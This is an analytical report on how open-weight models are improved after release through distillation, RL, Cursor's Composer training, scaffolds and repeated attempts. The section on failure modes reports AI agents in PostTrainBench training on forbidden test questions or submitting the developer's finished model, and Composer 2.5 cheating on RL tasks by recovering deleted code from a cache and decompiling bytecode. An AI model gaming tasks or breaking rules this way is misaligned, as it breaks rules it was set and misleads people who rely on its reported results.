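These runs can be very small. *π²* (2026) used LoRA to train gpt-oss-20b and a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 922 examples of reasoning over long texts. Each run took an hour and a half on four H200 GPUs, or six GPU-hours.

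### Learning from a stronger model

Small teams often lack good examples, and distillation supplies them. The stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student.

1. Collect questions, ideally with answers that a program can check.
2. Have the teacher answer each one with its reasoning written out, often several times. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, kept several different solutions to each question so that the student would see more than one approach.
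3. Filter the results. Xu and colleagues discarded questions that shared word sequences with the test sets. They rejected faulty solutions by checking answers, running code and taking a majority vote among models.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. The quantity to minimise is the sum of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token.
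5. Compare the student with its parent on held-out tasks.

Long reasoning traces cause trouble in step 4. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), trainers typically cut each trace at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so the student may never see how the longest ones end. Step 3 is getting faster. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports a selection method that matched a curated set of maths traces with 5,000 examples and was 53 times faster.

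### Learning from checked answers

RL needs no teacher, only a program that can check the model's attempts. The program might compare a final number with the known answer or run code against a set of tests. In GRPO, a widely used version, the weight given to attempt *i* is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where *R* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If a model makes eight attempts and gets two right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training raises or lowers the probability of their tokens accordingly. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

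RL costs more than distillation because the model has to generate new attempts throughout training, and each coding attempt needs a sandbox to run in. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues estimate that DeepSWE, a coding agent that another team made from Qwen3-32B by RL, took 9,180 H100-hours, or about $18,000 at $2 an hour. Starting from a smaller model makes RL affordable. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, each RL run on the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 took 168 to 401 GPU-hours, or one to two days on one eight-GPU machine. The coding company Cursor used a much larger budget for RL on Composer 2 and 2.5.

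### A worked example: s1-32B

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known small fine-tuning run, carried out at the start of 2025. The run started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is a fair baseline because it is Alibaba's finished model.

The researchers gathered 59,029 questions, about half of them from one large collection of maths problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer for each. They picked 384 questions from collections they trusted. From the rest, they removed badly formatted questions and any that the parent model or a smaller Qwen model could already solve. They then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long reasoning, until they had 1,000 examples in total. Only 53.6% of Gemini's answers to these 1,000 questions were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the new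 model to learn the process of reasoning.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours, consistent with the paper's figure of seven. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $14 to $21. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. These figures exclude the 59,029 Gemini responses, the roughly 100,000 gradings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that identified the easy questions, and every experiment before the final run.

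The team also used a technique called budget forcing when running the model. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the program replaces the stop with the word "Wait", so the model continues and often catches a mistake. The program can also cut the reasoning short. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 (30 maths problems) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
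| Parent, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B, training only | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On AIME's 30 problems, training raised the score from 8 to 15, and budget forcing raised it to 17. The 17 is the best score from five settings the team tried on those same problems, so 15 is the safer estimate. The MATH-500 gain, about 43 more problems out of 500, is the most certain. The science gain from training, 15 questions out of 198, is less certain because the paper's error ranges for comparisons on this test were about 15 points wide.

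Extra computing per question does not fully explain the gain. When the researchers let the parent answer each question up to 64 times and took a majority vote, it still scored below s1-32B. The choice of examples probably mattered too, because training on 1,000 taken at random gave only 36.7 on AIME. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as s1-32B's seven, and gave no clear improvement. But DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1-32B, did much better on AIME, so distillation can add more to a model of this size than it did in seven GPU-hours.

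### Where small budgets stand in 2026

SERA is the closest 2026 counterpart. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a coding agent. To generate training data, they gave a teacher model, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a randomly chosen function in one of 121 codebases and told it that a bug of some kind was nearby, whether or not there was one. The teacher made a change, wrote it up as a request, and then tried to reproduce the change from the request alone. A trajectory could qualify as training data if the second change shared enough lines with the first, so nobody had to write or run tests.

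The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified with 32,000 tokens of context, the amount of text the model can take in at once. GLM-4.5-Air was the teacher model, and the costs include generating the data.

| Training trajectories | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | – | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

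The first $75 added 9 points, and the next $2,900 added 13. The team's best model, trained on about 25,000 trajectories from the stronger GLM-4.6, reached 49.5%. The curve they fitted to the costs levels off at around 70%, but I would not rely on that figure. GLM-4.5-Air solved 50.5% under the same conditions, and the team acknowledges that a teacher's ability largely limits its student's.

This was a very large gain for the parent, but it hardly raised the level of capability available to the public, because the French company Mistral had already released a smaller coding model, Devstral-Small-2, for free. Devstral scored 50.0% on the same test, and 68% with 256,000 tokens of context. SERA's method has more to offer a company that wants a model trained on its own private code. The team estimates that this training costs about $1,300, but they could test the method only on public projects.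 On Django, a web framework, their specialised model solved 52.2% of the tasks and Devstral solved 51.3%, a difference within the noise.

People can now also leave fine-tuning to an AI agent. In the experiment mentioned earlier, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a raw model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100, at a GPU cost of up to $30. By November, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had raised the agents' score from 23.2% to 32.9%. The developers' finished versions scored 51.1%. The agents sometimes beat the developers on one narrow skill. For example, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's finished version scored 67%.

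### Ability elicited or ability added

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pre-training had already exposed the parent model to a lot of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated it. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* applies the same idea to post-training generally. The idea is also consistent with evidence in *Physics of Language Models* that basic skills are hard to teach with short post-training. If it is right, the parent model limits what a small budget can achieve.

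Akgül and colleagues looked for direct evidence by comparing RL-trained models with their parents token by token on maths problems. The models' most likely next tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the RL model's choice was almost always among the parent's top five candidates. Replacing the parent's token with the RL model's at those positions recovered the RL model's score exactly, but this was bound to happen because both models always took their most likely token. Even at these low rates, a long solution contains dozens of such choices, and knowing which of five plausible steps to take may be most of what makes someone good at maths.

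Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained LoRA add-ons on 50 problems that the parent model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, adjusting only the tokens where the parent was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cost $25 and raised the average score on six maths tests from 35.3% to 44.0%. A full RL run that they priced at $103,000 reached 43.6%. Mistral-7B, an older and weaker parent, rose only from 5.6% to 8.9%. Most of the parents were raw models, which probably inflates the gains.

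Fine-tuning on a few million examples can teach a model new skills that a thousand examples cannot. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that models with no pre-training scored surprisingly high on hard maths and coding tests after training on current fine-tuning sets, including one of about 3.2 million maths questions and answers. The high scores were on problems similar to the training data, so they don't show that fine-tuning can replace pre-training in general.

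Xu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, argue that reasoning can be compressed into a small model but broad factual knowledge cannot. They put a 3-billion-weight Qwen coding model through distillation and then RL in maths, code and science. It scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on remembering science, it scored 70.2%, against 82.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. The model still lacked facts after a lot of training, and training on a small budget would probably do worse. Users can partly make up for this by giving the model documents or a search tool.

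This suggests a cheap test to run before paying for training, which is to have the parent model try each target problem many times. If it succeeds occasionally, RL or a small set of distilled examples can probably make success more frequent. If it never succeeds, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the developer needs a teacher that can do the task and perhaps a great many examples.

### How it goes wrong

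The most common cause of a false gain is training on the test questions. In PostTrainBench, some agents did this even though the rules forbade it, and others downloaded and submitted the developer's finished model. Accidental overlap between training and test questions is harder to detect. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared any run of eight words or word fragments with the test questions, but a paraphrase could pass this filter. The best check is a test written after the training data. Xu and colleagues used LeetCode programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, and their model passed 123 of 128 first attempts. A derivative trained on contaminated data would typically score well on old benchmarks but closer to its parent model on new ones.

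Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at others. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL on maths with a fixed limit on the length of each answer. One Nemotron model, trained with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, later scored 9 points below its parent on a coding test when both could use 64,000 tokens, because it had learned to reason briefly and no longer used the extra tokens. At short lengths, the trained models did better than their parents, so tests at those lengths alone would have shown only a gain. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies a related loss, in which a reasoning model stops writing out its reasoning during fine-tuning. To catch such damage, testers have to rerun the parent's old tests at several answer lengths. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

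A student model can also pick up its teacher's style without its ability. When Shen, Tormoen and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and kept only its actions, the student solved 23.0% of tasks, slightly fewer than the parent model did before fine-tuning. With the reasoning included, it solved 41.0%. In chat models, a sign of this problem is that scores rise on tests where judges pick the answer they prefer but not on tests where a program checks the answer. Interconnects similarly notes that training on a few thousand instructions raises chat rankings but doesn't always improve harder abilities.

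Many gains are real but limited to one domain or set-up. SERA relies on the exact tool formats of the scaffold that produced its training data. In another scaffold, small differences can make it loop, for example by checking the same edit repeatedly. Training recipes can depend just as much on the parent model. SWE-smith, an earlier method for making coding data, produced a score of 32.6% with Qwen2.5-32B but only about 25% with the newer Qwen3-32B, which scored roughly the same before fine-tuning.

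### The dispute over distilling closed models

Many distilled sets come from closed models whose terms of use forbid training competitors on their outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic called distillation legitimate in general but objected to competitors extracting its models' abilities in breach of its terms. It also warned that models made this way would probably lack its safeguards.

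In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

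Limits on collecting a model's responses would be hard to enforce against small users. A company can look for thousands of linked accounts, but s1 needed only 59,000 responses for its initial pool and 1,000 for its final set, few enough that collecting them could pass for ordinary use. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) adds that developers may be able to stop direct collection but would struggle to stop people buying conversations from third parties.

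Even with perfect enforcement, outside developers would still have good teacher models. The s1 team soon made a second version, s1.1, and reported that it was better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes it as replacing Gemini's traces with traces from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues got 38.5% with GLM-4.5-Air as teacher and 30.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using similar numbers of examples, although the two teachers were about equally good at the task. They attribute the difference to GLM's longer, more detailed reasoning, and note that closed providers often hide their models' reasoning.

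The limits would matter more for gains above the level of the best open model, where only a closed teacher or RL can take a student further. They could also slow progress in the open models themselves. Outside developers depend on companies such as Alibaba and Z.ai for parent and teacher models. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, were the parents of s1-32B, SERA and VibeThinker-3B. If the American agencies are right, these companies owe part of their progress to closed models. It is hard to say how much weaker the next generation would be without distillation, because the two governments disagree about how much of it took place. Data already published would stay available, including the more than 200,000 trajectories from GLM models that the SERA team released.

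## Training an open model further on a large budget

The SERA team spent about $3,000 on turning Qwen3-32B into a better coding agent. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, probably spent thousands of times as much to do the same with a larger model. Its Composer 2, released in March 2026, started as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion weights, about 32 billion of which are used for each token. Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, are a good test of how much an outside company can improve a released model, though almost all the evidence comes from Cursor.

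### How Cursor trained Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) compares three open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, as starting points for further training. On a test about software libraries, K2.5 got 83.2% right, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, which measured how well a model could reconstruct a file after many edits and predict Cursor's private code. The team chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

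The team ignored coding-agent benchmarks when it chose a parent model. It had found them less predictive of the final result, because RL can drastically change a model's skill as an agent. This makes it harder to estimate how much a model improves after release, since its agent score on release day is the obvious starting point. By that measure, K2.5 looked weaker than GLM-5, scoring 36.0 on Cursor's own benchmark to GLM-5's 42.7.

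The first phase was continued pretraining, in which the model goes back to predicting the next token in a large body of new text. Cursor trained mostly on code and used most of the compute on passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter stage with passages of 256,000 tokens followed, and then a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this phase was almost on the scale of pre-training.

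To test whether continued pretraining helped the later RL, the team made three versions of a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model. Each version got a different amount of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The better a version predicted Cursor's code before RL, the higher the reward it earned afterwards. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence, but in the chess experiments described earlier, models with more pretraining also gained more from RL.

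The second phase was RL on coding tasks:

1. The system picks a task and starts a virtual computer with the relevant code on it. The model gets the same tools and scaffold that Cursor's customers use.
2. The model attempts the task several times. One attempt can run to about 50 turns of reading files, editing them and running commands.
3. Each attempt earns a reward for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, minus a penalty for effort.
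4. The training algorithm updates all the model's weights.

Cursor removed the division by the standard deviation from the previous section's GRPO formula. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are correct, but four earn a reward of 1.00 and four earn 0.99 because their style is slightly clumsier. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so GRPO would give the attempts weights of +1 and −1, as if half of them had failed. Without the division, the weights are +0.005 and −0.005.

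The effort penalty grows more slowly as an attempt gets longer:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here *x* combines the tokens, tool calls and turns the model has used, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty for an extra unit of effort is 1 at the start and 0.1 after 99 units. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy jobs without giving up on hard ones. If an attempt exceeds the 200,000 tokens the model can take in at once, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The final reward also applies to the summary, so the model learns to summarise well.

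### How much better it is than its parent

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores for K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold and also repeats the scores that Moonshot had published.

| Model and set-up | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2 in Cursor's scaffold | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |

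Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent has to complete through a command line. SWE-bench Multilingual contains 300 real problem reports from projects in several programming languages.

In Cursor's scaffold, Composer 2 beat its base model by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with the scores Moonshot reported for the base model, the gain is only 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, or two tasks out of 300. Cursor's researchers accept this and describe the two models as similar on SWE-bench Multilingual.

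K2.5 probably did worse in Cursor's scaffold because it had never been trained in it. Moonshot tests its models on SWE-bench in its own framework, whereas Cursor put a one-line request in front of each problem and gave no instructions about writing or running tests. GLM-5 also scored 6.4 points lower in Cursor's scaffold than its developer reported, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 2.0 points lower. Composer 2 was trained with RL only in that scaffold, so some of the 8.6 points must come from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

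The right baseline depends on the question. A Cursor customer who switches from K2.5 to Composer 2 gets the whole 8.6 points. For measuring how much more the weights can do, the fair comparison is with K2.5 in a scaffold that suits it, and the gain on this benchmark is then close to nothing. I would use Moonshot's baseline for questions about the public capability floor, because anyone can run K2.5 that way.

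The CursorBench gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Cursor's engineers made the test from their own coding sessions. Its tasks are closer to everyday work than those in the public benchmarks, with vaguer requests (a median of 390 characters) and bigger changes (a median of 181 lines, against 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench). Because the code is private, the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But Cursor designed the test and picked the scaffold. According to Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor also used CursorBench throughout training as well as for the final evaluation, which makes it as much a development set as a test set. The benchmark isn't rigged to put Cursor first, though, since GPT-5.4 scored 63.9, above Composer 2.

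Cursor also reports a result that bears on whether RL adds ability or only brings out what the parent model already had. In the chess experiments, RL improved a model's single attempts much more than its best of 16. Composer 2's average attempt and its best of several both improved during RL, which Rush takes as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. Rush may be right, but it could also be that the model at first failed every attempt at some tasks because it didn't know Cursor's tools, and that RL fixed this. Cassano's account combines the two explanations. Early in RL, Cassano thinks, the model mostly learns that it should be writing correct code, and further progress takes a lot of compute.

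### How much compute Cursor added

In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the parent model's training compute. Cursor used several times the parent's compute for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the parent and the rest from Cursor's training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Additional training and reinforcement learning accounted for 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5, which followed in May, according to Cursor's product page, *Composer*.

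If the parent's share of the total is *p*, the outside developer added (1 − *p*)/*p* times the parent's compute:

- Composer 2: 0.75/0.25 = 3 times
- Composer 2.5: 0.85/0.15 = about 5.7 times

These ratios allow a rough estimate in operations. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2, the base for K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so K2 needed around 3 × 10^24. Build Fast with AI, a blog, reads a chart on Cursor's site as attributing 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to K2 and another 7.5% to K2.5. That would put K2.5, including K2's pre-training, at 6 × 10^24 operations, Cursor's additions for Composer 2 at about 1.8 × 10^25, and its additions for Composer 2.5 at about 3.4 × 10^25. On this estimate, K2.5 falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while Cursor's additions for each Composer model exceed it.

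The extra training for Composer 2 would take about 12 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $25 million at $2 an hour. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish in just under four weeks, which fits Cassano's remark that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, not millions. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three because it depends on a blogger's reading of a chart and on how Cursor counted the compute the model used to generate its RL attempts.

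Composer 2 took four times as much compute as K2.5 in total, so Cursor's method beat ordinary scaling only if its compute-equivalent gain was above 4. The gain might well have been above 4 on Cursor's tasks but not on general knowledge. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and says Cursor wanted to fill it only with software engineering inside Cursor. Cursor has published Composer 2 scores only for software work, so the gain could have come with losses in other subjects.

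### What the next round of training bought

Composer 2.5 started from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. It scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench (Composer 2 scored 61.7), 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual (73.7), and 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench (52.2). So an outside developer could still get better results from K2.5 after already putting three times the model's original training compute into it.

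Cursor changed the training problems as well as the amount of compute. By the end of an RL run, the model was solving most of its problems, and it learns nothing more from a problem it always solves. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company kept finding and making harder problems, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model in training has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

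The new tasks gave the model more opportunities to cheat. Once, it found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker, worked out the file's format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools. An outside developer with equal compute but worse monitoring might miss such cheating and train the model to do more of it.

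Cursor also added feedback on individual mistakes, because a reward at the end of an attempt hundreds of thousands of tokens long gives little information about which step went wrong. For example, if the model called a tool that did not exist, the system inserted a hint listing the available tools just before the mistake and recorded the model's new probabilities for its next tokens. It then trained the model, without the hint, towards those probabilities at that step only. This is a form of distillation in which the model with the hint is the teacher, so the technique needs no stronger model.

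Composer 2.5 was competitive with the best closed coding models of the time on some tests. Cursor's page shows it nearly tied with Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench (69.3 against 69.4) and SWE-bench Multilingual (79.8 against 80.5), though GPT-5.5 was far ahead on Terminal-Bench, at 82.7. The closed models' scores come from their own developers, so the test set-ups differ. Cursor also cites Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, which ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents. That ranking is better evidence than CursorBench that the model is good, but it doesn't show how much of the quality came from Cursor. Measuring that would require a score for K2.5 under the same conditions.

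### Moonshot's further training of the same line

Moonshot AI kept training its models too. Its *Kimi K2.6* announced an open-weight successor to K2.5, and the company later published K2.7-Code. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, lists the same architecture for all three, as one would expect if Moonshot made the later models by further training. The table shows K2.6 beside the two Composers, with scores that each company measured using its own set-up.

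| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | public | 50.8 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2 | private | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | public | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | private | 69.3 | 79.8 |

K2.6 beat Composer 2 on both tests, and Composer 2.5 beat K2.6 by about 3 points on each. Differences that small mean little when models are run in different scaffolds, especially on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks. Moonshot, the original developer, and a well-funded outsider seem to have made roughly equal gains on coding from the same starting point. Moonshot specialised its model less narrowly, since its model card for K2.6 also reports large improvements over K2.5 in web research and in operating a computer's desktop.

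K2.6 is the model that matters for the public capability floor, because anyone who could afford to run K2.5 could switch to it and gain about 16 points on Terminal-Bench. The two models have the same architecture and a similar price per token. Someone forecasting K2.5's growth on its release day would have done fairly well by assuming that its developer would soon publish a better version.

### Private and public derivatives

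Cursor has kept the weights of its models private. Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor's products, including a kit for building agents on top of it, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. It is therefore part of the public frontier but does not raise the floor.

Private derivatives are also easy to overlook. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. If users had not noticed the references, an outside observer might have credited all of Composer 2 to Cursor.

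Cursor's published methods can still raise the floor indirectly. Its technical report covers the order of the training phases, the changes to GRPO, the effort penalty and many failures. For example, RL training in low-precision arithmetic diverged when the team used one scaling factor for a whole block of numbers, and using one per token fixed it. Fast approximate division caused another collapse after about a hundred steps. Knowing this could save a rival weeks of expensive failed runs. Cursor has also released some of its GPU code through open-source libraries.

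Cursor withheld the parts that are probably hardest to copy. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the data for the extra pre-training and fine-tuning as undisclosed. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano would not discuss the reward signal. Cursor also trains on its customers' reactions and ships an improved version every few hours. Outside teams have no comparable data. The published recipe therefore improves openly available models mainly when another company with a large cluster follows it and releases the result.

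### What chip controls can see

A hobbyist with a gaming card can't repeat this training. Cursor trained on Nvidia's B300s and wrote its low-precision code only for that generation of chips. The part of the job that updates the weights has to run on a single cluster with very fast connections between GPUs. Cassano said that Cursor could not spread it around the world, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI added that finding a cluster twice the size would have been significantly harder. Because there are few such clusters and few sellers, an authority that tracks chips, or asks cloud companies to report large customers, has a reasonable chance of noticing a run like this. It could act even after the parent model's weights were public.

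The rest of the training is harder to see because much of it can be spread across sites. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which doesn't require a fast connection between sites. For Composer 2, Cursor generated these attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe, and borrowed GPUs that normally serve its customers when demand was low. Each site needed the new weights after every training step. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but the changes from one step compressed to a few gigabytes, which the sites could download through ordinary cloud storage.

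The share of compute that can run outside the largest cluster depends on the software. Cassano said that a well-optimised system needs about one GPU generating attempts for every three that train, or a quarter of the total. Dzhulgakov said that generation conventionally takes two-thirds. A rule that counted only the chips in the largest cluster would therefore miss between a quarter and two-thirds of the compute in an RL run. It would miss less of the continued pretraining, which stays in one place.

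Very large derivatives of open models may also be temporary. By Cursor's figures, starting from K2.5 saved only 15% of the compute that went into Composer 2.5. The bigger saving was time. Cassano explained that learning to pre-train first would have delayed a useful model for a long time, and hoped that later versions would not need an outside parent model. Cursor then agreed to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, and SpaceX later bought the company. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI released in July, was the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). By the end of November, the Cursor product had become Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

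## Tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts

Cursor needed a large cluster to improve Kimi K2.5, but a scaffold is ordinary software that an outside developer can write on a laptop. Anyone who downloads it can use it with an open-weight model the same day. Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds and repeated attempts add. In one well-known experiment, a model's score rose by more than 40% for less than $36, while another experiment found no clear sign that two commercial coding scaffolds did better than the testers' own general-purpose ones.

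### One turn of the loop

Most scaffolds run the same basic cycle, often called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Suppose the task is to fix a bug:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a description of the bug.
2. The model writes some reasoning and asks for an action, such as running the program's tests.
3. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox and adds the output to the conversation.
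4. The scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses its next action.

The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens. The model remembers nothing between turns, so the scaffold has to resend everything each time. If the instructions and tool list take *P* tokens and every turn adds *h* tokens, a run of *T* turns reads

T·P + h·T(T − 1)/2

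input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns and soon dominates. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured *P* at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On a set of hard bug fixes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 turns in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each turn added 1,000 tokens, Claude Code would read about 7 million tokens and the minimal scaffold about 10 million. Liu and Han did find that the lightest scaffold used the most tokens with this model.

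### What richer scaffolds add

Scaffold developers have extended this loop in four main ways. With planning, the model writes a list of steps before it acts and updates the list as it goes. Memory management shortens or summarises old parts of the conversation so that the whole conversation still fits into the model's context window. A sub-agent does one part of the job in a separate conversation, with its own short history and a limited set of tools, and reports back. Raters choose among possible actions. In Triframe, a scaffold made by METR, an adviser proposes a strategy before every action, several copies of the model each suggest a next step, and other copies compare and rate the suggestions. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

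In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They tested the agent on ProgramBench, which gives it a working program and requires it to write source code that behaves the same way. The table shows the change in score, in points.

| Addition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and editing files | +3.5 | +4.6 |
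| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +4.5 | +5.9 |
| Compressing the conversation | −3.9 | −4.9 |
| All additions together | +6.2 | +7.4 |
| Claude Code instead | +7.6 | +9.5 |

Planning helped slightly, and general-purpose sub-agents made both models worse. The useful additions seem to have worked by guiding the model's exploration. When Qwen3.7-Max had to rebuild jq, a data-processing tool, it ran the original program 133 times in the minimal scaffold, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times, and its version passed 68%.

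Compression probably hurt because the models lost requirements they needed later. But it can help a lot when the context window is small, as it often is on cheap hardware. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens and compared a scaffold that kept the full conversation with one that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. The model fixed 43 of 169 bugs with the first scaffold and 72 with the second. For someone running a quantized model at home, that change of scaffold could matter more than any of the additions in the table.

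### Repeated attempts

A user can also run the whole loop several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. A user who stops at the first success, or after 20 failures, makes (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/*p* attempts on average, or about 8.8.

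To benefit from repeated attempts, the user has to be able to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, someone who picks one of 20 answers at random is still right only 10% of the time. Majority voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the user submits the first answer it accepts. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, and more attempts cannot raise the user's success rate above that. With a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the user would be right about 83% of the time after 20 attempts.

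The formula also gives too high a figure if *p* is the average over a whole benchmark, because a model's chance of success varies between tasks. A model that solves 10% of a benchmark on one attempt might have a 10% chance on every task, or it might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never solve the others. In the second case, 20 attempts add nothing. Real models fall somewhere in between.

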